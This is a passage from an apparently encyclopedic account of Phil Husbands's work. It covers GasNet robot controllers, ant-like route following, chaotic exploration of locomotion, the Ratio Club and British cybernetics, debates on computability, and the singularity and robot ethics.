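In an example with invented numbers, node B has default position 7, counting from 1, so k is 0.25. It receives 0.8 through an excitatory link, −0.3 through an inhibitory link and 0.5 from a sensor, a total of 1.0. With b at 0, its output is tanh(0.25), or 0.24. Node A, 2.5 units away, has been releasing gas 1 for two time steps, with r = 10 and s = 4. The concentration at B is e^(−0.5) × 0.5, or 0.30. B's new position is 7 + 0.30 × 4 = 8.2, which rounds down to 8. This raises k to 0.5 and B's output to 0.46, although its inputs have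 not changed.

After two more steps, the gas reaches its full concentration of 0.61 at B. B moves to position 9, k becomes 1 and the output is 0.76. The same concentration of gas 2 would have moved B down to position 2, where k is −2, and B's output would have been −0.96. A gas can therefore reverse a node's response as well as strengthen or weaken it.

### Telling a triangle from a rectangle

Husbands and colleagues tested GasNets on the gantry robot's hardest earlier task, telling a white triangle from a white rectangle. This time they made the lighting unreliable, with spotlights that switched on and off at random. Each controller used the brightness of a few single pixels in the camera image instead of averages over patches. The positions of these pixels were evolved.

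The controllers evolved in one of Jakobi's "minimal simulations". Such simulations include only the features of the world that the task requires, and vary everything else at random so that a controller cannot come to rely on it. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so the researchers could repeat each experiment ten times. The successful controllers also worked on the real robot, where each had to reach the triangle in at least 30 trials in a row to count as successful.

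They encoded the connections in two ways. In the "segments" scheme, a node linked to every other node inside certain wedges of the plane. In the "points" scheme, it linked to the nodes nearest to certain points. They ran evolution for each scheme with the gas on and with it off. The population was 100, and one generation meant evaluating 100 new controllers.

| Ten runs of each | Median generations | Mean generations | Mean evaluations |
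|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, gas on | 1,050 | 1,305 | 130,500 |
| Segments, gas off | 3,000 | 3,305 | 330,500 |
| Points, gas on | 825 | 970 | 97,000 |
| Points, gas off | 4,000 | at least 5,340 | at least 534,000 |

The means in the last row are lower bounds because four of the ten runs had not succeeded when the researchers stopped them at 10,000 generations. Both differences between gas and no gas were statistically significant. Since the two sides of each comparison differed only in the gas, this is good evidence that the gas helped on this task.

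The claim of a tenfold improvement is weaker. In *Evolving Robot Behaviours with Diffusing Gas Networks* (1998), Husbands reported that GasNets needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations as conventional networks. On the triangle task, the comparison was with Jakobi's earlier experiments, in which two older types of network each took about 6,000 generations. Those networks differed from GasNets in more than their lack of gas. With the segments scheme, a GasNet with its gas switched off still did much better than they did, so the gas explains only part of the improvement.

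The evolved networks were small enough to analyse. One had eight nodes, four of them for the motors, and used two pixels, one above the other. The robot turned anticlockwise until it saw something bright. A rectangle has a vertical edge, so both pixels lit up at nearly the same time. A triangle is wider at the bottom, so the lower pixel lit up first. The node connected to that pixel then released gas 2, which kept the upper pixel's node from responding, and the network locked into a new state. The robot then drove towards the triangle without using its vision again. A second pair of nodes used gas to switch the right motor off for one time step in every eight, which slowed that wheel and made the robot's path curve gently to the right. Most of the other successful controllers kept the target in view all the way.

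### Why GasNets evolved faster

Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison with different mutation rates, with and without recombination, and with genomes of fixed and variable length. GasNets evolved faster each time, so the advantage did not depend on a particular genetic algorithm.

The group's random sampling did not support one possible explanation, that good controllers are more common among GasNets. Very few networks scored above 50%, with or without gas. Good controllers are so rare that sampling could easily have missed a difference among the very best, but the group also found no measurable difference in how rugged the two search spaces were, meaning how abruptly the score changes from one network to its neighbours.

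Another possible explanation is neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged but can accumulate until a further mutation improves it. In *Local evolvability of statistically neutral GasNet robot controllers*, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea (2003) found that evolving GasNets went through long periods without a change in fitness. The chance of finding a better controller nearby varied during the run, especially while one type of controller was taking over the population. These findings do not explain why GasNets evolve faster than networks without gas. In 1998 Husbands and colleagues had even suggested that neutrality might be greater in the points scheme, where runs without gas were more likely to get stuck.

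Smith and colleagues favoured an explanation based on timing. A robot's controller has to match the timing of events, such as how long a target takes to cross the robot's view as the robot turns. In a GasNet, a mutation to s can make a gas build up over one time step or over eleven. A network without gas has no such setting and must produce delays through loops of connections. To test this explanation, the researchers took a GasNet and a network without gas that used the same strategy, changed the environment and let both evolve again. They then repeated this with a larger sample of controllers. The GasNets adapted faster. This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from testing a prediction.

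*Flexible Couplings* (Philippides, Husbands and colleagues, 2005) takes its title from another proposal. A GasNet combines an electrical and a chemical process that work on different scales of space and time and are only loosely connected, so evolution may be able to adjust one without ruining the other. This is compatible with the timing explanation. However, the original design does not separate the processes completely. Moving a node changes its distance from every source of gas and often changes its connections too, so a single mutation can disturb both processes.

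In 2007, Vargas, Di Paolo and Husbands began to study a version of the GasNet without a spatial layout. They continued in *A study of GasNet spatial embedding in a delayed-response task* (2008), in which a robot had to respond after a delay. If a network can work without distances between nodes, the useful part of the gas analogy is the slow change in each node's response, and the spreading cloud is unnecessary.

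The choice of task also matters. In 2003 Philippides and colleagues wrote that most forms of GasNet evolved significantly more easily than every other type of network they had tested, over a wide range of tasks. Walking is a natural test of the timing explanation because the legs must move in rhythm, and in 2004 G. McHale and Husbands compared GasNets with other networks as controllers for two-legged and four-legged walking. The alternatives included continuous-time recurrent neural networks, in which each unit has its own evolved speed of response. These networks later evolved more readily than GasNets on a shape-discrimination task that required no internal timer or rhythm, so GasNets are not the best choice for every task. The result also suggests that the original comparison, between networks with and without gas, may have shown the value of adjustable timing in general, which a designer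 can provide without gas.

Twelve years after the first GasNet, the group was still trying to separate the possible causes. *Spatial, Temporal, and Modulatory Factors Affecting GasNet Evolvability* (Husbands, Philippides and colleagues, 2010) compared GasNets with different restrictions on layout, timing and the effects of the gas, again on a visual task. Timing remains the best-supported explanation, but most of the evidence for it comes from one laboratory and one kind of task.

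### Following routes like an ant

Other Sussex research drew on animal behaviour. Many robots navigate by building a map and repeatedly estimating their position on it, which can take a lot of computation. Bart Baddeley, Paul Graham, Husbands and Philippides proposed a simpler method in *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (2012). An ant generally faces the way it is walking, so each view it remembers from a route also indicates a direction of travel. To follow the route again, it can turn on the spot, compare what it sees with its memories and walk in the direction that looks most familiar.

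A robot can do this by comparing raw camera images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the views at headings of 0, 30 and 60 degrees differ from their closest stored images by 12, 4 and 9 units. The robot sets off at 30 degrees, where the difference is smallest, then repeats the process. It does not need to recognise landmarks, divide the route into stages or determine its location.

In simulation, the model learned routes through cluttered surroundings that resembled those of desert ants. Husbands, Shim and colleagues later reviewed this research in *Recent advances in evolutionary and bio-inspired adaptive robotics* (2021). They emphasised the role of the ant's innate behaviour, which gives it useful views to learn from, and noted that the method can still work after the robot has been moved off its route. Because the robot relies only on the view, the method is weak where two places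 look alike but require different directions.

### Using chaos to find ways of moving

In *Chaotic Exploration and Learning of Locomotion Behaviours* (2012), Yoonsik Shim and Husbands studied how a robot can learn to move when its controller has no information about its body. They drove the joints with neural oscillators, small circuits that produce rhythmic signals. At first the oscillators had no direct connections, but they affected one another through the body, because moving one joint changes the forces on the rest.

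Such a system can behave chaotically. It follows fixed rules, but tiny differences grow quickly, so it passes through many patterns of movement without settling into one. Shim and Husbands used this chaos to search for useful patterns. While the robot performed poorly, for example by moving too slowly, the controller kept the system chaotic. As performance improved, the controller reduced the chaos until the robot settled into a useful pattern. The controller then stored that pattern by adding connections between the oscillators. If damage made the pattern ineffective, the search could start again.

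The method found ways for simulated robots with various bodies to move. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it needs no population, because a single robot does the searching while it moves. A person must still define good performance. Shim and Husbands developed the idea in several more papers, the latest in 2019. The 2021 review reported chaos at every level of the system, from the neural signals to the movements of the body. Husbands's selected publications for 2025 and 2026 include no further work on chaotic movement or ant navigation.

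## The history and prospects of machine intelligence

Scientists were building machines to study the nervous system long before the GasNet. Husbands has researched the history of this practice with several colleagues, and has also written about where it might lead.

### The mechanical mind

In *The Mechanical Mind in History*, Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008) use "mechanization of mind" to mean the attempt to formalise and understand the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour in both animals and machines. The underlying idea is that intelligent behaviour comes from a wholly mechanical process, whether its parts are nerve cells, electronic valves or lines of a program.

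In *A brief history of machine intelligence from a British perspective*, Husbands starts with Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that mind is a property of suitably organised matter. In 1834 Charles Babbage began work on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that was to read its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events.

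The editors of the 2008 book believe that researchers who forget this history risk pursuing dead ends, and that British cyberneticians in particular have received too little attention. Husbands's short history supports this view. In the 1940s and early 1950s, research on machine intelligence was closely tied to brain science. In 1956 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky held a workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called artificial intelligence, and the field turned towards programs that manipulate symbols. For a time "AI" meant only that approach. Yet McCarthy himself proposed using computers to explore Craik's internal models, so even symbolic AI had roots in British psychology. Biologically inspired methods returned to prominence from the late 1980s.

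Publication dates show who had certain ideas first, but they are weaker evidence of influence, because later researchers may have reached the same ideas independently. The story also favours the biological tradition to which Husbands belongs. A historian more sympathetic to symbolic AI might point out that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program that solved mathematical problems by 1956.

### The Ratio Club

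Husbands and Holland used archives, private papers and interviews in *The Ratio Club* to reconstruct the history of a dining club where 21 British scientists discussed cybernetics between 1949 and 1955. John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, founded the club. He wanted members who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", a reference to *Cybernetics* (1948) by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. He barred professors so that junior scientists could argue freely. Members usually met in a basement at the hospital, where they ate, drank beer, heard a talk or two and debated.

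The members included Alan Turing, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the robot builder Grey Walter, the radar mathematician Philip Woodward and the statistician Jack Good, who had broken codes with Turing. Horace Barlow, later a leading neuroscientist of vision, was still a PhD student. Many had worked on radar or gunnery during the war. The biologists among them had come to see radar as an artificial sense organ and wondered whether the mathematics for extracting a signal from noise could also explain natural senses.

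Husbands and Holland list 38 meetings, one of them cancelled. Ashby circulated 28 suggested topics, from the role of noise in the brain to how cybernetics might improve the civil service. Bates spoke on telepathy. In December 1950, more than forty years before the Sussex gantry experiments, Turing proposed machines that would learn during their lifetimes and, through a form of artificial evolution, over generations.

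Ashby had already built a machine to demonstrate his theory of adaptation. His homeostat, finished in 1948, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet. The magnet's position represented something an animal must keep within limits, such as its body temperature. Each unit sent a current to the other three, and the total current reaching a unit turned its magnet. If a magnet swung too far, switches kept changing the machine's settings, more or less at random, until all the magnets stayed within their limits. Ashby could then disturb a unit by hand and watch the machine find a new stable arrangement.

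The psychologist William Hick doubted in 1947 that a long enough series of random changes would always lead to stability, and Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof. In a simple model where each new setting has the same independent chance p of being stable, the machine needs 1/p settings on average. If p is one in ten, it needs an average of ten, and the chance that the first 20 all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If p is one in a million, it needs an average of a million. This kind of search gains nothing from a setting that nearly works, whereas a genetic algorithm can breed from partial successes.

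Walter's robot tortoises had a light sensor, a touch sensor and only two artificial neurons, but could find their way to a recharging station when their batteries ran low. One flickered and jigged in front of a mirror. Walter wrote that in an animal this might count as evidence of some self-awareness. Because the circuit was so simple, the example also shows how easily an observer can read too much into behaviour.

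The meetings also frequently covered information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon had just published. At one meeting Ashby discussed how much information an animal's genes must contain. Thomas Gold, later a famous astrophysicist, objected that once the machinery for producing an organism exists, a single bit can trigger something very complicated. Similarly, in evolutionary robotics a short genome can specify a large network if the rules for building it are suitable.

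Husbands and Holland argue that the club mattered because many members became eminent and the meetings influenced their research. Members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of the main journal of information theory. The meetings' influence is harder to show, because Bates had selected exceptionally able people and some brought their main ideas with them. Ashby, for example, had been publishing on adaptation since 1940.

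Barlow provides the best evidence for the second. Bates sent him Shannon's papers with his invitation to the club, Woodward's talks taught him information theory, and he later applied it to the senses. He argued that the nervous system recodes incoming signals to remove redundancy, the part of a message that repeats what the rest already conveys. As evidence against this accumulated, he began to argue that the brain exploits redundancy instead. Barlow described much of his later work as "flowing from those evening meetings". Woodward and Westcott, a control engineer, enjoyed the club but felt they had given more than they received.

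The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave the Ratio Club's opening talk, which disappointed almost everyone, but he returned as a guest. Husbands and Holland's *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* found that McCulloch and the British researchers influenced each other. He also belonged to the American circle around the Macy conferences, which published transcripts of their discussions. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) pointed out that the Ratio Club's influence is harder to trace because it spread through its members. Williams's thesis on the club, *A serendipity of mavericks* (2024), calls it a "crucial, yet little known" episode in post-war British history.

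### Interviews with the pioneers

The 2008 book ends with Husbands's interviews with Barlow and four others: Maynard Smith; John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms; Oliver Selfridge, who built an early pattern-recognition system; and the theoretical neuroscientist Jack Cowan. The interviewees helped to edit the transcripts, and the editors checked facts and added notes. This made the interviews more accurate but also gave the speakers a chance to tidy their recollections.

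The research on the Ratio Club shows both the value and the limits of such memories. Gold and Harold Shipton, who contributed recollections in 2002, had died by the time the book appeared. But half the surviving members remembered pronouncing the club's name "rat-ee-oh", while the other half remembered pronouncing it like the ordinary word "ratio". Letters and notes from the time are better evidence for such details, but they rarely record what a scientist learned from an evening's conversation.

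### Can a computer do everything a mind does?

Members of the Ratio Club often debated whether the brain works like a digital computer. The physicist Donald Mackay was convinced that it does not, and he also doubted that it is an ordinary analogue computer. Husbands has returned to related questions in recent papers with F. Rodriguez-Vergara, including *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026).

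The question depends on the definition of a computable function, which Turing's work made precise. A function is computable if some program can produce the right answer for every input in a finite number of steps. Some functions are not computable, as the following example shows. All the programs that answer yes or no for each whole number can be put in a numbered list. Consider the function that, for each number n, gives the opposite of program n's answer to n. It differs from each program n on input n, so no program computes it.

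Whether any part of cognition is like this is a separate question. According to one familiar argument, cognition is computable because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as necessary. The second premise is open to dispute, because many physical quantities vary continuously and small errors can grow quickly. However, a simulation could behave like a typical brain without predicting exactly what one person will do.

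A deeper objection is that simulating something does not always produce it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated mind might likewise have no experiences. Defenders of computation reply that simulating some processes does produce the real thing, as when a simulated addition gives a real sum. The two sides therefore disagree about whether thinking and experience are more like addition or a storm. Reasoning and problem-solving look more like addition, because their results can be used directly, but the comparison doesn't show whether experience does too.

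Husbands and Rodriguez-Vergara had already studied "organizational closure" in the Game of Life in a 2024 paper. A system is organizationally closed when its processes produce and maintain one another, as those in a biological cell do. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that change according to fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears one square away diagonally every four steps, although the cells that make it up keep changing. Every step is computable, so any closure in the game requires only computation. Their 2025 papers concern agency and "protocognition", simple forerunners of cognition.

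### Is the singularity near?

Even if some aspects of the mind are not computable, a computer might still outperform people at research. The best-known argument for a singularity requires no more than that. Good published it in 1965, long after his time in the Ratio Club. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

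How fast this would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would fit into two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made, ten redesigns would take 1,023 years.

Husbands (2021) discussed the singularity in *Robots*, a book for general readers. In *Phil Husbands, Roboty*, a review of the Polish edition, Dąbek (2025) reports that Husbands found no convincing evidence that the singularity was near and considered the danger less serious than some people believe. This is a weaker claim than saying a singularity is impossible. Husbands also asked whether superintelligent robots are inevitable, and ended the book by stressing that the future of robots is still open and that it is up to everyone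 to make the best use of them. On that view, people's choices would help decide whether superintelligent robots ever exist.

His judgement about the evidence is now out of date. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and was doing a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it. Machines now help to design better machines, as Good suggested they could. No singularity has happened, and it is uncertain whether improvements will keep getting easier, but the evidence for a near singularity is much stronger than it was in 2021.

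Husbands could reply that his subject was robots, which he defines as machines that use sensors to gather information about the world and actuators, such as motors, to act on it. A computer can check a mathematical proof exactly and try many approaches quickly, whereas a robot has to deal with friction, wear and unreliable sensors, and each attempt takes time. Machines' progress in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to when robots will match people at physical work.

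His critics can reasonably reply that Good's argument does not require a body, because AI research takes place mostly in software, and an AI system that excels at research could also work on robotics. The slower progress of robots is therefore a reason to expect physical work to change later, but it is weak evidence against a singularity. It would help settle the disagreement to measure whether AI-led research keeps speeding up and how quickly robots learn unfamiliar physical tasks.

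Husbands's history of the field gives reason to be wary of confident predictions, whether optimistic or pessimistic. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised much of Britain's basic research on machine intelligence, and the research's funders made deep cuts. Hinton moved to the United States, where he helped develop the backpropagation algorithm for networks with several layers. Neural networks later became central to the field again.

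In November 2023 Husbands discussed the book on the *Brainland* podcast. Barrett (2023), in his notes to *ROBOTS*, lists among the topics Husbands's views on "the current media hysterics regarding the immediate dangers of AI". This wording is from the notes and may not be Husbands's own. It suggests that he thought some coverage was exaggerated, but the notes contain no testable forecast. He also read from a scene in the book that imagines robotics 600 years from now. His list of selected publications includes only one later work on these subjects, the book's 2024 Spanish translation.

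### Jobs, military robots and responsibility

Much of *Robots* is about problems that do not depend on superintelligence. Husbands estimated that 13 to 15 million robots were in regular use in 2019, in industry, hospitals, schools and elsewhere. According to Dąbek, Husbands argued that robots with some autonomy and primitive intelligence were already appearing on roads and in homes, and that armed forces were using them. Ethical, legal and philosophical questions about robots had therefore become practical. This argument has held up better than his judgement about the singularity because it relies only on machines that already existed.

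Husbands asked whether robots will take people's jobs and whether people should let them. Employment figures can help answer the first question but not the second. Two managers might agree that a machine would replace 50 warehouse workers and still disagree about whether to buy it, because one gives more weight to lower prices and the other to the workers' livelihoods. Similarly, tests can measure how often a military robot identifies its target correctly, but people would still have to decide whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill.

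Husbands was not especially worried about cyborg technology, which combines machines with the human body. He thought nearly all its uses were medical and beneficial, and that regulation was adequate. His conclusion would weaken if non-medical uses became common or regulation failed to keep up with the technology.

Many writers use "robot ethics" to mean the ethics of how people make and use robots, and "machine ethics" to mean attempts to build moral principles into the machines. Husbands uses "robot ethics" for both. The difference matters when a robot does harm, because an engineer can try to make a robot behave well without assuming that it can deserve blame.

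Dąbek's claim that Husbands thinks autonomous robots should themselves bear social and moral responsibility is doubtful. Dąbek gives no quotation for it, and later in the review describes Husbands as asking whether the makers of advanced robots should be responsible, and who should answer when something goes wrong. The claim also fits poorly with Dąbek's own view that AI has no conscious self and pursues goals set by people.

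There is a good case for holding people responsible when a robot causes harm. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the manufacturer may have fitted a poor sensor, the owner may have skipped maintenance, or the operator may have sent the robot somewhere unsuitable. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to prevent the next accident, whereas blaming the robot would let them avoid the consequences.

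The case is harder when the controller has evolved or learned its behaviour, because nobody wrote the rule that caused the accident and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it, so blaming an individual may be unfair. But someone still chose the fitness function or training data, tested the robot and decided to release it. The law can also require a company to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. This would compensate the pedestrian, though it would leave open whether anyone deserves moral blame.

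Husbands also asked whether machines with humanlike intelligence and self-awareness would inevitably acquire human vices such as greed, hatred and a tendency to violence. Dąbek thinks nobody can know yet. He argues that AI learns from data that reflect human failings but has no hormones or biological needs. A machine can also go wrong without any human vice, as the gantry robots did when they chased reflected light.
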